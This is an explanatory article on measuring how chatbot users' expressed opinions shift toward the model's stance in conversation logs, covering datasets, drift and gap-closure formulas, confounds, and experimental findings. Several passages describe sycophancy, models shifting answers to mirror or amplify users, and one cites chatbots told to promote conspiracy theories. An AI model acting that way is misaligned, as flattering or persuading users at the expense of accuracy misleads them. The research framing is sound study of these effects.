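# Detecting Stance Drift in Chatbot Conversation Logs

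## Chat logs, stances and what counts as drift

Stance drift is a shift in the opinions a person expresses to a chatbot toward those in the chatbot's own answers. It can happen within one conversation or build up over months, and the person may not notice it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed messages using a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. People ask them about politics, health, money and the news, and ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, according to *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The companies that run these chatbots store conversations. Detecting stance drift means searching these records with software for signs that users' positions have moved toward the model's, preferably without anyone reading a particular person's chats.

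Chatbots' stances attract interest because chatbots talk to many people, more or less in private. If a chatbot's answers lean one way, each person sees the lean only in replies that nobody else sees, whereas a newspaper columnist's readers mostly know the columnist's slant and can argue with it in public.

### Why anyone would look in logs

Researchers usually run an experiment to find out whether a chatbot changes people's minds. They recruit people, ask their opinion on an issue, have them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. With random assignment and a comparison group, this design can establish cause. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their own views. But participants in such studies know they are being studied, they don't choose the topic, and the researchers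 have often told the model to persuade them. Someone asking a chatbot about her lease is in a different situation. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, make a similar criticism of laboratory research on chatbots in general, where participants follow instructions and engage actively, while real users are often hurried, playful or unmotivated.

Waiting for users to complain works for faults they can see, such as a wrong date or a rude reply. It fails for stance drift almost by definition, because a user who adopts a view without noticing what led her to it thinks of the view as her own and has nothing to report.

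Logs avoid both problems because nobody assigned the topic, and both sides of the exchange are recorded whether or not the user noticed anything. But Zhu and colleagues, who worked with about 140,000 logged sessions, state that current data of this kind cannot settle causal claims. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, add that a transcript preserves what users say next but reveals little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

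### What a log contains and who has one

A conversation log is the stored text of exchanges between users and a chatbot in ordinary use. A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. A session is one continuous conversation, and "across sessions" means several conversations by the same user. Other data can accompany the text. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists several kinds, including the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser type, and the date and time of each request. Public copies usually contain less data. ShareChat, the corpus that Yan and her co-authors built, holds 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had chosen to share through public links. It gives times for individual turns only for ChatGPT and Grok, and the model version only for those two and Gemini. The exports that Biswas and Lin analysed don't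 record clicks on sources or browsing elsewhere.

Companies hold by far the most chat logs, and they seldom let outsiders see them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had access, through Microsoft, to 812,650 conversations by 11,905 users of its Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. Microsoft identifies users by account logins and cookies, so they could follow one person from month to month with some confidence. Anyone without that access can use public corpora, of which researchers have used WildChat most heavily.

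Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the *WildChat* conversations by offering free chatbots in exchange for permission to publish the logs. They put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers host models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, which otherwise cost money at the time. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the team might publish their conversations. The first release contains 1,039,785 conversations, gathered between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024 from about 205,000 IP addresses. Each comes with its times, a rough location, some browser details and a hash of the IP address, which is a string of characters computed from the address. The same address always yields the same string, so a researcher can group conversations that probably came from one person without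 seeing the address.

The team had to reconstruct sessions from individual server requests. Each request contained the whole conversation up to that point, so they linked requests by matching these histories, along with IP addresses and browser details. They relaxed the rule on IP addresses because some users' addresses changed mid-conversation.

WildChat is of limited use for studying drift in current models. About three quarters of its conversations ran on GPT-3.5 and the rest on early versions of GPT-4, which are now several generations old. How GPT-3.5 summarised a political dispute is weak evidence of what a current model would write. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson used only its conversations from before September 2024 because they found so many templated, machine-like requests in the last year of data.

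Zhao and colleagues warn that Hugging Face visitors tend to have ties to IT, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble the heaviest users of Bing Copilot much more than the casual ones. WildChat's conversations are also short, and only about 41% have more than one turn and 3.7% more than ten. Drift within a session requires at least two statements from the same person, with a reply in between, on a subject where people take sides. Zhao and colleagues found a considerable number of political prompts, including questions about whether Putin was right to invade Ukraine, but about 62% of the 1,000 conversations they sampled were requests for help with writing.

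Drift across sessions is even harder to see in these logs. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that looked like shared networks from the larger release, which left 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 hashed addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 each. Someone who chats from both home and the office counts as two users, while a family behind one router can count as one. Zhu and colleagues, working from a subset of the first release with 211,414 sessions, found 2,032 users who had held at least ten sessions over at least fifteen days. That is enough to study habits, but it is a small sample for studying opinions on any single issue.

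Other public collections have different weaknesses. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, but they come from a site built for trying and comparing models, and the dataset includes little information about users. *@GrokSet* (2026) covers 182,707 threads in which people on the social network X addressed the chatbot Grok between March and early October 2025. Those users were writing in public, which makes it harder to change one's mind quietly. ShareChat's conversations are longer than WildChat's, averaging 4.6 turns against about 2.5, and its users were not taking part in a data-collection scheme at the time. However, it only includes conversations that users later chose to share.

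### A conversation about rent control

Suppose a user opens a session by writing that rent control, a legal cap on what landlords may charge, seems to her a good idea on balance, and asks for a summary of the evidence. The answer leans against rent control. One paragraph covers tenants in controlled flats, who pay less and move less often, and the rest covers landlords who take flats off the market and higher rents elsewhere in the city. She asks follow-up questions, and ten turns later she writes "so it mostly backfires". This invented conversation is unusual only in its length, which would put it among the longest few per cent in WildChat.

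A stance is a position for or against a stated target, with a direction and a strength. Here the target is rent control, and the user starts out mildly in favour. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition. An analyst therefore has to write the proposition down first ("cities should cap rents", say), since the same message can support one proposition and have no bearing on another. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016), an early and widely used paper, uses the labels "in favour", "against" and "neutral", with the warning that a lack of evidence for either side does not make the writer neutral. If our user had only asked for the summary, her stance would have been unknown. For strength, Liu and colleagues use the five-point scale common in surveys, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". On that scale she starts at "agree",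 and her last remark reads like "disagree".

Stance is separate from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example of calling a policy "harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. A program that judged stance by counting negative words would misclassify this as opposition.

A log reveals only the user's expressed stance, the one their words convey. Burnham builds this into his account of stance detection, which asks what a human reader with the relevant context would infer that a text expresses. Checking what the writer privately thinks takes a second source of information, such as a survey, which chat logs lack. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) compared people's tweets with their own survey answers about Donald Trump, masks and lockdowns, using Twitter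 handles they had provided.

Stance drift is a change in which a user's expressed stance moves closer to the stance of the model's outputs, within a session or across sessions. To find it, an analyst needs the user's stance before, the stance of the answers she received, and her stance after, all on the same target. Without the stance of the answers, the analyst can see that the user changed her mind but not whether she moved toward the chatbot's position or away from it. The definition also doesn't require the chatbot to have caused the change. If our user turned against rent control because of a phone call from her brother, who is a landlord, her messages would still show stance drift.

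### Things that look like drift

The gap between a user's stance and a chatbot's can narrow because either one changes. Suppose a user who supports rent control objects to a chatbot's summary of it, and the next answer is more favorable. The two stances are now closer, although the user's has not changed. Models often do this, and the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Models' positions also shift when no human is present. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models debated one another and answered the same questionnaire after every turn. Some models moved toward neutrality, some reversed their position, and others kept a strong position they had been assigned. Scoring the model's stance only from its first answer is therefore not enough.

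The word "drift" can be confusing here because other researchers use it for changes in the model or in a message. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) concerns models that gradually depart from an assigned role. Liu and colleagues use "stance drift" for the distortion of a message between sender and receiver, while the sender's opinion stays the same. In their tests, one model call writes an argument from a given stance, a second infers the stance from the argument, and the two stances often differ.

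Changes of topic also cause false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found that users frequently switch subjects within a conversation, in one example from feeling depressed to requesting web code. A switch that large is easy to distinguish from a change of opinion, but smaller ones are harder. Our user might begin with rent control in general and end with a total rent freeze in her own city, and a person can consistently favour the first and oppose the second.

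Reinforcement is a user's existing stance growing stronger when the chatbot agrees with it. If the summary had praised rent control and she had ended by calling it the only decent housing policy, her stance would have moved even though she and the chatbot had not disagreed. When the chatbot shares the user's stance but expresses it more strongly, both labels fit, and an analyst has to decide beforehand which one to apply. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model that slants its answers on housing needs correcting on housing, whereas a model that agrees with whatever users say will strengthen opposite convictions in different people, and the average opinion across all users may hardly change.

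Most published log studies measure something close to drift rather than drift itself. Biswas and Lin sorted 368,644 user replies from ShareChat and WildChat by whether the user accepted, checked or challenged the chatbot's previous message, and 28.7% were checks or challenges. They counted a reply as accepting if the user carried on without visibly objecting, and they did not compare the user's position with an earlier one. Hicke and Tomlinson did follow individuals over time and found that their habits hardly changed, but these were habits such as the kind of task and the complexity of the messages. They did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

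### Four questions about one remark

The user's first and last messages look far apart, but they show a change of stance only if "it" in "so it mostly backfires" refers to the same thing she favoured at the start. By the eleventh turn, "it" may refer to something narrower. The person or model labelling the messages can also misread one of them, and a single misreading is enough to create an apparent shift.

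The remark may not show what the user believes. It might be her own conclusion, but it might equally be a paraphrase of what the chatbot has just told her, or a line for a school debate in which she has to argue the other side.

The chatbot may not have caused the change. She may have asked for the evidence because she was already having doubts, in which case a search engine or a balanced summary would have led her to the same stance. Or she may have read a newspaper article during a two-hour break. A log with a timestamp for each turn would show the break but not the article.

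Whether she learned something or was misled depends on the chatbot's answer. If the summary was accurate and told her things she had not known, her change of mind was learning, which is what she came for. If it left out good studies on the other side, she was misled, even though her own messages could be word for word the same. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the answer against the evidence on housing, which the log doesn't contain. Even then, people who agree about the evidence can disagree about how much the security of current tenants should matter compared with the interests of people still looking for a flat.

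## Measuring movement toward the chatbot's position

To turn the definition of stance drift into a calculation, place each stance on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). Call the user's first stance $u_0$, her last stance $u_1$ and the model's stance $m$. Directional drift is then

$$D = (u_1 - u_0) \times \operatorname{sign}(m - u_0)$$

The sign term is +1 if the model stands higher on the scale than the user did at first, −1 if it stands lower, and 0 if they started level. So $D$ counts the steps she moved, and it comes out positive when she moved in the model's direction. Gap closure is the share of the original distance that she covered:

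$$C = \frac{u_1 - u_0}{m - u_0}$$

In the rent-control conversation, the user began mildly in favour ($u_0 = +1$) and the answers leaned against ($m = -1$). Suppose she had ended with "so it could go either way", which scores 0. She would have moved down one step, and the model was below her, so her drift would be (0 − 1) × (−1) = +1 and her gap closure would be (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. Her actual last remark, "so it mostly backfires", scores −1, which gives a drift of +2 and a closure of 1, because she ended at the model's position.

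Closure, the share of the initial gap that a person covers, allows comparisons between people who started at different distances from the chatbot's position. Someone who began at +2, talked to a chatbot at −2 and ended at +1 has a drift of +1 toward the chatbot but covered only a quarter of the gap.

Psychologists who study advice have used the same ratio for decades under the name "weight of advice". *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits it to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer. Participants in the 2023 study worked out the monthly payment needed to reach a goal, saw the average of GPT's answers, and answered again. A weight of 0 meant they had ignored the advice, and 1 meant they had adopted it fully. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets the ratio by treating a person's final answer as a weighted average of her first estimate and the advice. $C$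 is then the weight on the advice, and $C/(1 - C)$ is how precise she considers the advice relative to her own estimate. A closure of 0.5 would mean she considered the two equally precise, and 0.75 would mean she considered the advice three times as precise. This interpretation makes sense for a monthly payment, but opinions on rent control mix estimates with values, so for those it is safer to read closure only as how much of the gap the person closed.

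### Where the formulas fail

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* warns that closure, as a ratio, is unstable when the model's stance is close to the user's first one. For example, if an analyst averages the labels of several answers and gets $m = 0.8$, a user who goes from +1 to 0 has a closure of 5. Labelling mistakes also distort closure more when the gap is small. Misreading the last message by one step changes closure by 0.25 when the gap is four steps, and by 1 when the gap is one step. Dividing all users' total movement by their total starting gap helps, because users who started near the model then no longer dominate the average.

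The financial-literacy study winsorized closure values, raising anything below 0 to 0 and lowering anything above 1 to 1. This is risky in logs because it can turn random labelling errors into apparent drift. Suppose nobody changes her mind, every gap is two steps, and labelling errors move the last stance up or down one step equally often. The errors produce closures of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. Raising the negative ones to 0 makes the average positive.

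A closure above 1 means that the user moved past the model's position, and a closure above 2 means that she finished farther from the model than she began. For example, a user who starts at +1, talks to a neutral model ($m = 0$) and ends at −2 has a drift of +3, but she started one step from the model and ended two steps away. A positive drift score therefore doesn't guarantee that the two stances came closer.

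A five-point scale also distorts small movements. Someone can go from firmly in favour to barely in favour and score +1 both times, while a person near a boundary moves a full step by changing very little. A user who starts at +2 can only stay there or come down, and extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones regardless of what happened in between, so a moderate chatbot will appear to draw users with strong opinions toward its position.

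Often $u_1$ doesn't exist, because the user asked her question, read the answer and left. The right entry is then "unknown" rather than "no change". An analyst also can't assume that users who write again are typical, because someone who has just changed her mind may be more likely to say so, or may prefer to keep quiet.

Comparing only the user's last message with the chatbot's answers requires one user statement instead of two, but it can't distinguish movement from prior agreement. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a set of experiments on how people use a model's predictions, points out that a person whose final prediction is close to the model's may have started far away or nearby. In chat logs, many users will have agreed with the chatbot before they typed anything.

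Both formulas fail when the model reinforces the user's existing position. If the user starts at +1, the model is also at +1, and the user ends at +2, her opinion has hardened. But the sign term is 0, so her measured drift is also 0, and closure requires dividing by zero. To record this change, an analyst needs a measure based on which side the model takes.

### Switching sides and shifting in strength

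A common approach is to record only whether people changed their answer. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had participants pick a statement such as "I agree with the topic" before and after five to ten rounds with a chatbot. Any difference between the two choices counted as an "opinion shift", even a change from agreement to "I am not sure". A move away from the chatbot's view would also count.

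*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) uses two measures of belief change. A belief switch happens when a person ends up on the other side of the question. A belief shift is how far their conviction moved toward or away from the AI's side. Participants rated their beliefs on a slider from 0 to 100, which they could not leave at 50. The researchers then subtracted 50 from each rating, so that the sign showed the side and the size showed the strength. With $x_i$ for the belief before, $x_p$ for the belief after and $a$ for the AI's side (+1 or −1), a switch occurs when $x_p \cdot x_i < 0$, and the shift is $a \cdot (x_p - x_i)$.

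In the preregistered experiment, 304 participants in the United States each judged 24 claims. Half were factual, and the AI always answered those correctly. The other half were opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the AI supported the participant's first view on these half the time. For each claim, participants set the slider, read one AI message, said which side they thought the message took, and set the slider again with their first answer still marked on it. The messages varied in detail (few or many facts, figures and citations) and in tone (hedged, neutral or very confident).

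Participants switched to the AI's position in 21.0% of trials. In 28.7%, the AI agreed with them and they became more certain, and in 9.0% they still disagreed with the AI but became less certain. Counting only switches would miss these last two groups, which make up more than a third of trials. Beliefs did not change in 22.1% of trials and moved away from the AI's position in 19.3%.

Messages with a neutral tone produced more switches than hedged ones and a larger shift (by about 5.8 points in the regression). Very confident messages also increased the shift, by about 3.4 points, but had no detectable effect on switches. Detailed messages increased both. A researcher who recorded only switches would therefore have missed the effect of a very confident tone.

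In the experiment, answers to opinion questions shifted by an average of 10.9 slider points, but one step on a five-point scale covers 25 if the labels are evenly spaced. A shift of 10.9 points would therefore usually leave a person's label unchanged. An average over many users can still detect shifts of this size, because some people start close enough to a boundary to cross it.

Participants in the experiment saw a single AI message on a given topic and could not reply. Because every trial included a message, the experiment can compare kinds of message, but it cannot show how much beliefs would have shifted if people had answered twice without seeing one.

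Belief shift also disagrees with directional drift in some cases. The table works through five, taking the AI's side from the sign of $m$.

| Case | $u_0$ | $m$ | $u_1$ | Drift | Closure | Belief shift | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter ends undecided | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | +1 | No |
| Supporter changes sides | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 1 | +2 | Yes |
| Model agrees, user hardens | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | Undefined | +1 | No |
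| Milder model calms a strong supporter | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Neutral model calms a strong supporter | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0.5 | Undefined | No |

In the fourth row, the user has moved to exactly the model's position, which is stance drift by definition. But belief shift records her as moving against the model, because the model is on her side of the question. Chatbots often give moderate answers to people with strong opinions, so this case will be common, and an analyst who uses belief shift alone will understate how far such users moved toward the chatbot's position.

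### Who moved

Both drift formulas have the user's movement in the numerator. Measuring only the distance between the user and the model gives a different result whenever the model moves, and one experiment suggests that the model often moves more than the user does.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. Another debated the topic with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had told to start on the opposite side. A third group debated a version that was also given the participant's age, job, self-description, survey answers and initial argument. Both debate groups had to chat for at least ten minutes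 and send at least five messages. Everyone rated their agreement before and after on a nine-point scale, which the researchers later compressed to five points.

People's ratings changed by 0.75 points on average after reading the statement, 0.87 after the ordinary chat and 0.93 after the personalised one. The chat groups did not differ significantly from the readers, whose ratings changed without any chat. These are absolute changes, so someone who moved away from the chatbot's position counts the same as someone who moved toward it.

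The model's position changed more than the participants' did. The researchers measured its final position by giving it the finished conversation and asking it to rate its own agreement. It moved by 1.19 points in the ordinary chats and 1.48 in the personalised ones, usually toward the middle rather than all the way to the participant's side. In the ordinary chats, the average gap fell from 3.46 points to 1.71, and the gap narrowed in 71 of 84 chats. The model did most of the moving in 44 of those 71, the participant did in 22, they moved equally in three, and they swapped sides in two. Jiang and colleagues report that the model did most of the moving in 62% of chats, which is 44 out of 71. Out of all 84 chats, the figure is 52%.

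Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. Asking users about influence may therefore be an unreliable way to detect it, since they may not accurately report even changes in the chatbot.

The researchers had assigned the model its opening position, so some of its movement could be a return to what it would have written without instructions. A chatbot that starts from its own default might move less. The arithmetic still applies to ordinary chats. If the rent-control user stays at +1 while the model's answers soften from −1 to 0, a dashboard tracking the distance between users and the model would show the gap halved, although her drift and closure are both 0.

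A change in the model's stance complicates the measurement even when the user's stance also changes. Suppose a user starts at +1 and ends at +2, while the model starts at −1 and moves to +2 after some pushback. Her drift is −1 relative to the model's opening stance, because she moved away from it, and +1 relative to its closing stance. The second figure seems closer to what happened, since she moved further in her original direction after the chatbot switched to her side. But a program that scored only the model's first answer would count her as having resisted the chatbot.

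### Fixing the model's stance

An analyst can obtain $m$ either by labelling the answers the user saw in the transcript or by asking the same model a neutral question in a fresh session.

An advantage of estimating $m$ from the transcript is that the user read those answers. Only answers before her last statement should count, since later ones cannot have influenced it. But the answers also depend on what she said. If she opens by saying she supports rent control and the chatbot plays up the case for it, then $m$ partly reflects $u_0$, and the measured distance between them is smaller than it would be for a user who asked neutrally.

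Users also don't always read a stance the way an analyst does. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants misidentified the side that the AI's message took in 9.8% of trials. When the researchers went by the side participants thought the message took, moves against the AI fell from 19.3% of trials to 12.2%, so some of the apparent resistance was misreading.

A neutral question gives a value of $m$ that doesn't depend on the user. The question has to go to the same model version, more than once and in several wordings, because "Should cities cap rents?" and "Do rent caps help tenants?" may well get answers with different slants. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats the way researchers construct test prompts as a confounder in measuring political stance. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write some of the prompts and gave it their own framing of each debate so that it would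 not supply one.

An analyst also cannot assume that a chatbot is neutral by default. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, models with no assigned side settled at different levels on the questionnaire. Grok 4.1 remained more supportive, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint.

Even a single model can take one stance in conversation and give a different one when asked directly. In *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), models talked to each other and each separately rated the original proposition. A model could concede an argument in the dialogue without changing its overall rating by as much. Jiang and colleagues also collected their final ratings by asking directly, so these may not match what participants took from the last few replies.

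It makes sense to compute $m$ both ways where possible. If the answers in the log are closer to the user's opening position than the model's answer to a neutral question is, the model has probably shifted its answers toward her position, and the difference roughly measures its sycophancy.

Companies can estimate the model's side of the exchange across all their traffic. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, describes one such attempt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, the test used 500 prompts on 100 topics, with questions worded from liberal through neutral to conservative. OpenAI looked for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and the model presenting political opinions as its own. Another, which OpenAI calls "user escalation", is mirroring or amplifying the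 user's stance, the model's half of reinforcement. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that a version of GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased).

OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, which is further evidence that $m$ depends on how the user writes. It then applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, code and homework. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, up to a tenth of those could be biased. OpenAI also designed and ran the test and supplied the model that scored the responses. The evaluation covered only what ChatGPT wrote and did not measure whether users' opinions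 changed afterwards.

### How long a shift lasts

An analyst also has to decide when to take the last reading of a user's stance. The user's final statement in a session comes minutes after she read the chatbot's answers, and an experiment on values suggests that movement recorded that soon can disappear quickly.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 adults in the United States three consecutive tasks. In each task, participants read a real dilemma (for instance, whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay), wrote advice for the person facing it, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. During the second task, three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. A fourth group read a fixed text combining the three models' considerations.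 The researchers told the chatbots to act as a thinking partner, to recommend nothing and to advocate no values. The first and last tasks involved no AI.

The questionnaire asks people how much they resemble a series of short descriptions, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues subtracted the score for values concerned with other people and the social order from the score for personal values such as ambition and independence. After the conversation, this measure of personal focus had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points more in the chatbot groups than in the reading group, a small to medium effect. Most of the effect came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. The three chatbots moved people in much the same direction.

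By the end of the third task, which took about six minutes, the difference between the chatbot and reading groups had almost disappeared. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the reading group's score, which had been rising all along, rose by another 0.11. The third task also used a new dilemma, so the design cannot separate the effect of time from that of the new subject. The people who chatted spent nearly four minutes longer on the second task than those who read, so some of the original shift may have come from extra time thinking rather than from the exchange.

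This is not stance drift, because the prompt gave the chatbots no position on values. There was no $m$ to approach, so only the change $u_1 - u_0$ is defined. But if a brief conversation can move people's answers for a few minutes with no one arguing for anything, some of the movement between the first and last message of a session may be equally short-lived. The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later.

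Jiang and colleagues used a classifier to label changes of stance from one message to the next. People changed stance most often early in the debates and less and less as they went on, although their final ratings were close to their initial ones. A graph of the stance at every turn can show this back and forth, which a comparison of the first and last statements would miss, but it requires many more labels and so creates many more chances for labelling errors.

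To find out whether a change lasted, an analyst can look at the user's first statement on the subject in a later session, before the chatbot has replied. This requires following the same user over time.

### Following a person across sessions

Hashed addresses sometimes split one person into two, which loses the person's second statement but creates no false drift. Merging two people under one address is worse, because a couple who share a router and disagree about rent control will look like one person who keeps changing sides. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to limit this in WildChat by discarding any hashed address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. The rule removed only 3,099 addresses, but these accounted for 677,000 conversations. Account logins link conversations more reliably, but they reduce privacy by tying a person's chats together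 under one identifier.

A user's starting position is also uncertain, because someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year may have done most of her drifting before the log begins. Hicke and Tomlinson had no record of when their Bing Copilot users first tried the chatbot, so they dropped everyone who appeared in the first three months of the data and assumed that most of the rest were new. A study of drift could use the same filter.

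People also stop using chatbots, and not at random. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that leans against rent control has 100 users. Half support rent control (+1) and half oppose it (−1), so the average stance is 0. If 30 of the supporters get annoyed and leave, the average among the remaining 70 falls to −0.43. Monthly averages would show opinion moving toward the chatbot's position, though no one changed their mind. Comparing each person's stance over time removes this error, but it leaves only the people who stayed, who may be the ones who found the chatbot agreeable.

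Few users return to the same political question in a later session, and those who do are often addressing a different proposition. A user who discussed rent control in one session might talk about her own landlord in the next. Scoring the second session as a stance on rent control would produce meaningless numbers, so a careful study keeps only pairs of statements on the same proposition and accepts a far smaller sample.

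Some chatbots also have a memory that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, which undermines the assumption that $m$ comes from outside the user. If the chatbot has stored that a user rents and supports tenants' groups, its later answers on housing may lean toward her because of what she wrote in an earlier conversation. The log won't show the reason unless it also records what the memory supplied. The personalised chatbot of Jiang and colleagues roughly approximates this, since it had each participant's background and initial argument. It conceded more than the ordinary chatbot (about 1.46 points against 1.20, relative to the control group), but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, so the evidence for a difference is modest. The comparison also covers only a single conversation, while real memory builds up over months.

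### How stable users' habits are

Hicke and Tomlinson followed Bing Copilot users over six months of 2024 and found that their habits hardly changed. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from one to 49, and another 250 from those active for longer. Over a user's time with the chatbot, message complexity rose by 6 to 10%, and task completion (how often the chatbot did what the person had asked) rose by at most 2%.

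The user base as a whole changed about three times as much over the same six months. Simple factual lookups, for example, fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%. Hicke and Tomlinson trace this mainly to newcomers who behaved differently from earlier users. They also found that the heaviest users had been different from the start. As in the hypothetical rent-control example, the average shifted a good deal while individuals hardly moved, though here people joined instead of leaving.

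Zhu and colleagues found a similar steadiness in how 7,955 WildChat users worded their requests in the first message of each session. The researchers separated what a person wanted from how the person asked for it. Users settled on a small set of phrasings within a handful of sessions and kept using them for very different tasks. Text patterns from a person's earliest sessions came back 5 to 50 times more often than they otherwise would have. People who tried more varied wording early on tended to stay longer.

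Neither study measured opinion. "Law and politics" is a subject label in the Copilot data and doesn't record which side anyone took. The first message of a session can't show a change that happens later in the session. A person could open every conversation for a year with "give me the pros and cons of" and still reverse her view on rent control in that time. Stable habits therefore don't show whether beliefs are stable.

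A stance classifier that compares a person's wording in March with her wording in September could easily mistake a new style for a new opinion if she constantly changed how she phrased things. Settled phrasing makes this less likely. But Zhu and colleagues found that users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting with their wording again. So when a company replaces its model, the stance of the answers and the style of the questions may change in the same week.

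## What a typed message shows about a belief

Suppose a log shows that a user typed a message in favour of rent control and, ten turns later, one against it. To conclude that she changed her mind, an analyst has to accept four things about each message.

1. It conveys a stance on the proposition in question.
2. She asserts that stance in her own voice.
3. She means it.
4. She still believes it after the chat ends.

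Stance drift is a change in the stance a user expresses, so detecting it only requires knowing what stance each message conveys and whether the user is speaking for themselves. Claiming that chatbots are changing people's minds also requires evidence that users meant what they wrote and that the change lasted.

### Whose opinion the words carry

The simplest difficulty is that some questions express a stance and others don't. "Does rent control reduce the housing supply?" conveys no stance, although the person asking may well have one. "Why do people still defend rent control when it never works?" plainly conveys opposition. An analyst who discards all questions will lose real statements of opinion, but one who keeps them has to decide how to classify "doesn't rent control just make landlords sell up?", which could be an objection or a request for reassurance.

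The linguist John Du Bois, in his chapter on the "stance triangle" in Englebretson's *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007), treats taking a stance as a public act in which a speaker evaluates something, positions herself, and aligns to some degree with other people. The corners of the triangle are the speaker, the other party, and the thing they are both talking about. Du Bois holds that a reader needs to know who is taking a stance, what it is about, and which earlier stance it responds to in order to interpret it. A reader can often tell only what the stance is about from the words of a single message.

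A user might paste in a 900-word newspaper column against rent control and type "summarise this". The message contains a strong stance on the proposition being studied, but it is the columnist's. A stance classifier that treats the whole message as the user's own words will record her as a firm opponent of rent control. If she had said earlier that she supported it, and the chatbot's answers leaned against it, the analyst would count her as a clear case of drift.

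A user's beliefs are harder to judge when she asks for an essay, because she writes some of the words herself. For example, a student might ask for 500 words against rent control and then type "make my second argument stronger, landlords need certainty". Here "my" refers to the essay, so the message may not express her own view. This is common because much of WildChat consists of requests for help with writing.

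In role-play, the message that sets up the role may come long before the statement it explains. For example, a user types "you're the tenant, I'm the landlord", and six turns later "the cap is theft". Read alone, the second message looks like a clear statement of the user's own view. Giving the classifier the whole conversation helps, but people also leave a role without announcing it, so even a careful human reader will sometimes have to guess.

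### Whether the user means it

A person can write in her own voice without meaning what she writes, for example when she plays devil's advocate. A supporter of rent control who types "but landlords would just leave the market" may be testing how well her side can answer the point. Playing devil's advocate can also hide a change of mind. Someone whom the chatbot has largely persuaded may keep raising objections to test her new view, and she will then appear unpersuaded throughout the log.

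People also misstate their views because of who might be listening. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. He used it to explain why East European regimes that appeared to have public support fell so quickly in 1989. Users might be more candid in a chat than on social media because no crowd is watching, but an employer may be able to read chats on a work account. Some users also misdescribe themselves for tactical reasons. A tenant might write "as a landlord, I think the cap is unfair" because she expects a franker answer.

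An experiment gives some idea of how far written stance and belief can differ. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot told to argue for or against it. In one of the four studies, 1,272 participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 and wrote a mock social media post about the theory, both before and after the chat. They also said how likely they would be to share each post. Five language models scored the posts for stance, and they agreed with a human coder on its direction for 87% of a sample of 150 posts.

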